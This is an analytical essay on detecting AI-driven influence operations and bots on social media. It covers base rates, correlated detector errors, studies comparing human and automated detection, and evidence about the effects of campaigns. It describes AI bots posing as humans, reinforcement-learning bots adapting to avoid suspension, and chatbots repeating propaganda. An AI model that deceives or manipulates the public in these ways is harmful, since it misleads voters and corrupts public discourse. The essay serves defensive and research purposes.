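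A pool of accounts drawn from public suspicion also reflects which accounts people tend to check. Visitors to Botometer were much more likely to check accounts that posted about politics or cryptocurrency, and rarely checked K-pop fans, who also post a great deal. An analyst should record how a pool of accounts was assembled, because others need that information to work out the starting odds.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

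The 88% holds only if the wording test wrongly flags 2% of genuine accounts whether or not the link test has already flagged them. This is rarely true, because members of a real campaign group share the same links and repeat the same slogans. If one test wrongly flags an activist, the other probably will too.

The wording test would flag 1,980 genuine accounts if it were run on the whole pool. In the worst case, all of them are among the 4,950 that the link test flagged. The two tests together would then flag 720 operation accounts and 1,980 genuine ones, a precision of about 27%. The precision of real pairs of tests falls somewhere between 27% and 88%, and the published error rates don't show where.

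Classifiers can also share mistakes because their developers often train them on the same labelled datasets. If annotators marked careful trolls as genuine, classifiers trained on those labels will have learned to do the same.

An analyst can measure how often both tests wrongly flag the same account by running them on accounts known to be genuine, ideally those of people who discuss the same subject as the suspected accounts. If the tests' mistakes are unrelated, both should flag the same ten or so accounts in 10,000 (5% of 2%, or 0.1%). If they both flag the same 100, a second flag is much weaker evidence than it would be if the mistakes were unrelated.

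It helps to combine different kinds of evidence. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* sets out a framework for tracing campaigns to their sponsors that sorts evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types. Two accounts may use the same slogans because their owners share opinions, but shared opinions don't explain why two websites carry the same rare analytics tag.

Checking a random sample of the flagged accounts by hand gives the most direct estimate of precision. If a reviewer judges that 88 of 100 sampled accounts belong to the operation, the true precision is probably between 80% and 93%, assuming those judgments are correct.

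### Can people tell?

People often can't tell AI from humans. Yan's participants, who worked with undisclosed AI teammates, did little better than chance at identifying them, and *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text with 50 to 52% accuracy. But the people in such tests usually see a few texts or a short chat, while an analyst can read an account's whole history.

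*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used data from a more realistic setting, a five-day experiment on a social media site built for research. The site had 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Four programs each ran 20 bots and promoted one position, such as that genetically modified food is safe or that the United States should tax fortunes above $50 million.

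The programs used reinforcement learning, receiving rewards for winning over users and penalties when the site's automated detector suspended a bot, so they adapted as the experiment went on. Most published detectors have been tested only on bots that don't change their behaviour in response to detection.

The researchers recruited 225 Americans online, but only 86 took an active part, 32 of them every day. The researchers asked participants to use the site for at least half an hour a day and then list the accounts they suspected, but nobody told them whether they were right.

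Participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the 80 bots, so pooling their reports could catch at most 42 bots (53%). The best pooling method, which gave more weight to participants who had judged better, had a precision of 67%, a recall of 51% and an accuracy of 64.5%. To calculate the weights, the researchers needed to know which accounts were bots. A platform could approximate this by auditing its users' reports, but an outside analyst usually can't.

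Accounts that participants reported more than once were more likely to be bots. Of the 30 accounts reported once, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of the 19 reported twice and 86% of the seven reported four times. These groups are small, and requiring more than three reports didn't raise precision further.

The 67% also needs adjusting for how rare bots are. One detector in the same comparison flagged every account and still had a precision of 51%, so about half the accounts used for scoring were bots, compared with 26% of accounts on the site. These figures suggest that participants wrongly reported about a quarter of the genuine accounts in the scored group. If people made mistakes at that rate in a pool where one account in a hundred belonged to an operation, about 2% of their reports would be right. Users of a real platform would report a smaller share of genuine accounts, but they would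 also catch fewer than half the bots.

#### Do people get better with practice?

La Gatta and colleagues found that participants did not improve over the five days. Participants made only five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their performance stayed level from the second day on. Five days is a short time, and it is hard for people to improve if they never find out whether they were right.

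In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle school students got better at spotting an AI player in a live game. Their odds of voting for the right player rose by about 21% with each round. They were also more effective on the second day, when they made more deliberate use of the AI's known limitations. A separate set of adjudicated judgements was about 92% accurate on both days, so the AI had probably not become easier to spot. Unlike social media users, the students knew an AI was present and could watch a handful of players closely. The analysis also rests on only 215 votes.

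Building bots doesn't seem to teach people to spot them, or at least doesn't make them feel that they can. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities tried to sway a presidential election in an invented country, with 4,000 AI characters as the voters. The teams' bots wrote just over seven million posts on a purpose-built social media site, about 60% of everything there.

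The organisers surveyed 256 students beforehand and 83 afterwards. Confidence in spotting bots did not change. Of 69 respondents asked whether they could tell rival teams' bots from the built-in characters, 40% thought they could, 32% were neutral and 27% said they found it difficult. The survey measured confidence, not accuracy, so some of the confident students may have been wrong. All the accounts in that question were also automated, and telling them apart is a different problem from telling a bot from a person.

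The competition had no defensive phase, so students practised manipulation but not detection. Teachers planning a similar exercise should know that afterwards the students reported less guilt, shame and anxiety about spreading misinformation.

Groups may judge better than individuals. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), Elmas examined a Reddit forum where users decide together whether images and videos are AI-generated, and found that combining many unreliable judgements filtered out some of the mistakes. As the title suggests, this advantage may not last, and volunteers who enjoy the puzzle are not representative of users in general.

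### People and software together

La Gatta and colleagues also tried automated detectors on the adaptive bots. Detectors with only their usual training were 39% to 56% accurate, in a pool where guessing would give about 50%. The one that flagged every account was trained on caverlee-2011, the honeypot dataset that Botometer also started with.

People and detectors seldom flagged the same accounts. La Gatta and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the participants and each detector was never above 0.09. The researchers conclude that people and software notice different things and so complement each other.

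That may be so, but good detectors would agree more often, because both would usually be right. If two detectors were each right nine times in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the accounts. The participants and the detectors agreed on about half. This low agreement therefore also shows that at least one of the two judged poorly.

The detectors improved after the researchers retrained them on labelled accounts from the experiment. The researchers then combined several detectors, with and without the participants' reports.

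| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' pooled reports | 67% | 51% | 65% |
| Best retrained detector, by F1 | 71% | 79% | 68% |
| Weighted combination of detectors | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| The same, plus participants' reports | 87% | 68% | 80% |

Adding people's reports to the combined detectors raised precision by four percentage points and did not change recall. With 80 bots in the pool, that means about eight wrongly flagged accounts instead of eleven. This helps the three users no longer wrongly flagged, but most of the improvement came from retraining and combining detectors.

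The researchers recommend another combination, "meta voting", partly because of its reported F1 of 0.80. But its reported precision of 0.741 and recall of 0.746 give an F1 of 0.74, so the 0.80 looks like an error. With an F1 of 0.74, meta voting does no better than the best single detector.

Retraining the detectors each day on accounts that participants had reported helped about as much as retraining on correct labels, and sometimes more. One detector's F1 fell on the second and third days, when there were few reports to learn from, but rose by 20% on the fourth. This may be the study's most practical finding for an analyst facing a new operation with no labelled accounts, because a few dozen careful human judgements can start to replace the missing labels.

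### Does behavioural detection still work?

Meta says in its August 2026 report that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective against AI-enabled influence operations" because AI can't completely mask signals such as how accounts behave and connect.

The networks in the report all used AI, so they are good evidence that such methods can catch operations of this kind. The report doesn't show what share they catch, because it includes only networks that Meta found. At least one discovery didn't begin with Meta's own detection, since a tip from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute network.

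A network's size is weak evidence of how early Meta caught it. About 200 accounts followed the Burke Institute's Pages, but another Russian network, aimed at countries from Ukraine to the Central African Republic, had 64,600 followers and had spent about $27,600 on ads. Meta doesn't say how long each network had been running. The dates each network was created and removed would be more informative than follower counts, which may include fake accounts.

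Two investigators who work separately could estimate how many networks neither has found, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one finds 20 networks and the other finds 15, with five in common. The second has found a quarter of the first one's networks, so if the second has also found a quarter of all networks, there are about 60 in total. This estimate would be too low, because companies share tips and careless operators are easier for everyone to find, and both increase the overlap. It would still give the public a minimum figure, which it doesn't have now.

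Independent tests give mixed results, and they measure different things.

- **Real AI bots.** Coordination tests identified the fox8 bots almost perfectly, which supports Meta, but one careless operator ran them all.
- **Simulated AI bots.** *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, cites an experiment called BotSim in which detectors trained on older datasets lost accuracy on a botnet run by language models. It also points out that most coordination tests depend on surface similarities, such as identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing.
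- **Adaptive bots.** La Gatta's untrained detectors did about as well as guessing, and retraining helped a good deal.
- **Autonomous agents.** *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents acting without direct human control produce coordination patterns like those of real campaigns. If so, tests for coordination should still have something to find.

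None of these tests directly contradicts Meta. The detectors that failed mostly examined single accounts using public data, whereas Meta can also see logins, devices and payments. Outside analysts don't have those records, so Meta's confidence doesn't apply to their tests.

Meta is less sure about the future. It says removing networks tends to displace operators more than stop them, and that the period in which defenders have an advantage is "real, but likely not indefinite". The claim also covers only operations in which people still did much of the work.

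### Detection and effect

A finding that an operation exists, even if correct, doesn't show whether the operation changed anything. The best study of effects on votes, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that had appeared in their timelines.

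The researchers estimate that at least 32 million Americans could have seen one of the Agency's posts in the eight months before the election, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the last month, an average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts arrived through retweets by accounts the user followed. Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the Agency mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

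Respondents placed themselves on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and said how far apart they thought the candidates were. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers from before the campaign with those from just before the vote. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinion or perceived polarisation. For 17 of 18 measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small.

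The model estimated that support for Trump was 0.18 percentage points lower with the exposure than without it, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Trump would have lost without Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and his widest margin among them was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. The study therefore makes a decisive effect very unlikely but does not rule it out. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so any effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller than the effect on these users.

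The estimates depend heavily on the most exposed 1% of the sample, about 15 of 1,496 people. The researchers counted posts in timelines, which users may have scrolled past. They did not assign exposure at random, so they don't claim to have measured cause and effect. They studied only Twitter, not Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of campaign emails. Still, the finding agrees with that of Gallacher and Heerdink, who detected small, short-lived changes in Reddit conversations, and with research showing that ordinary campaign advertising seldom changes many votes.

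#### Has AI made operations more persuasive?

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, published before and after it started using AI. After the change, the site's output doubled and its articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The credibility result that Schroeder and colleagues cite comes from this campaign. The study compares AI-assisted propaganda with the older kind, so it can't show that either changed how readers acted.

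*Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), found something similar across several operations. AI had clearly made production faster and larger in scale, but it had not clearly brought the better, more sophisticated campaigns that researchers had expected.

Laboratory results are more striking. In Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), *Scaling Laws*, the psychologist David Rand discusses research in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Participants in such studies have agreed to a conversation and stay for it, but an operation has to find strangers and hold their attention, and most fail to do so. Persuasive models would matter most to an operator who had already found an attentive audience, as the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView did by posting where people had asked for arguments.

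In October 2026, DiResta concluded that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion. That is a fair reading, as long as "uncertain" isn't taken to mean "ineffective". Nobody has studied a recent AI-assisted operation the way Eady and colleagues studied the Internet Research Agency, and current limits on platform data would make that hard to do.

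#### Changing the subject

Some operations may not aim to change minds. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. In one, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could count posts on X that contained both words and attribute the rise to the story. On average, a story made up about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared, Linvill says in an interview by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

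The method mainly needs post counts, which are easier to get from X than the posts themselves, so other analysts could use it. Its main weakness is that the counts include people who mock or debunk a story as well as those who believe it. The 11 stories were also well documented, and including ones that nobody noticed would have lowered the average. Even so, 8% of the discussion of a wartime leader is a measurable effect, and an opinion survey would probably have missed it.

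Operations may also reach people through AI products. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. A user who asks a chatbot about a rumour may trust the reply more than a stranger's post. A tool that tests social media accounts would not detect this exposure.

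### False consensus and lost trust

An operation can damage more than votes and opinions. Schroeder and colleagues worry about fabricated consensus, in which many accounts make a view look common. Journalists, election monitors and officials who use social media to gauge public feeling may mistake that view for national opinion. Where few people are online, as in much of Africa, the false impression can then reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth, with no trace of its source and often without the correction. People who stop trusting what they hear may also become less willing to follow health advice or support a peace process.

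Linvill makes a related argument that politicians can act on what they believe the public thinks. On this view, an operation could succeed without persuading any voters, and Eady's null result would not be evidence that it failed.

AI agents could plausibly shift people's opinions by joining a discussion in large numbers, but there is little direct evidence that they do. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* reports that, in simulations, adding 80 opposing AI agents to a discussion raised the share of participants against a position by 12.5% on abortion and 33.2% on capitalism. The participants were also language models, and people may be harder to persuade. Schroeder and colleagues describe how harm could occur and propose research to test this, but they don't claim to have measured the harm.

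Talk about influence operations can also erode trust. Eady and colleagues note that a foreign campaign may succeed through the domestic reaction to it, and the argument over 2016 was large. On a Lawfare podcast, Thomas Rid of Johns Hopkins University described a feedback loop in which collective fear of influence operations helps draw more players into the business. Contractors gain from that fear because clients pay for what they believe works.

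Elmas cites research showing that people on Twitter increasingly called each other bots to discredit one another in political arguments. Careless detection makes such accusations seem more credible. If an analyst published all 5,850 accounts that the link test flagged, 4,950 of the people on the list would be genuine users.
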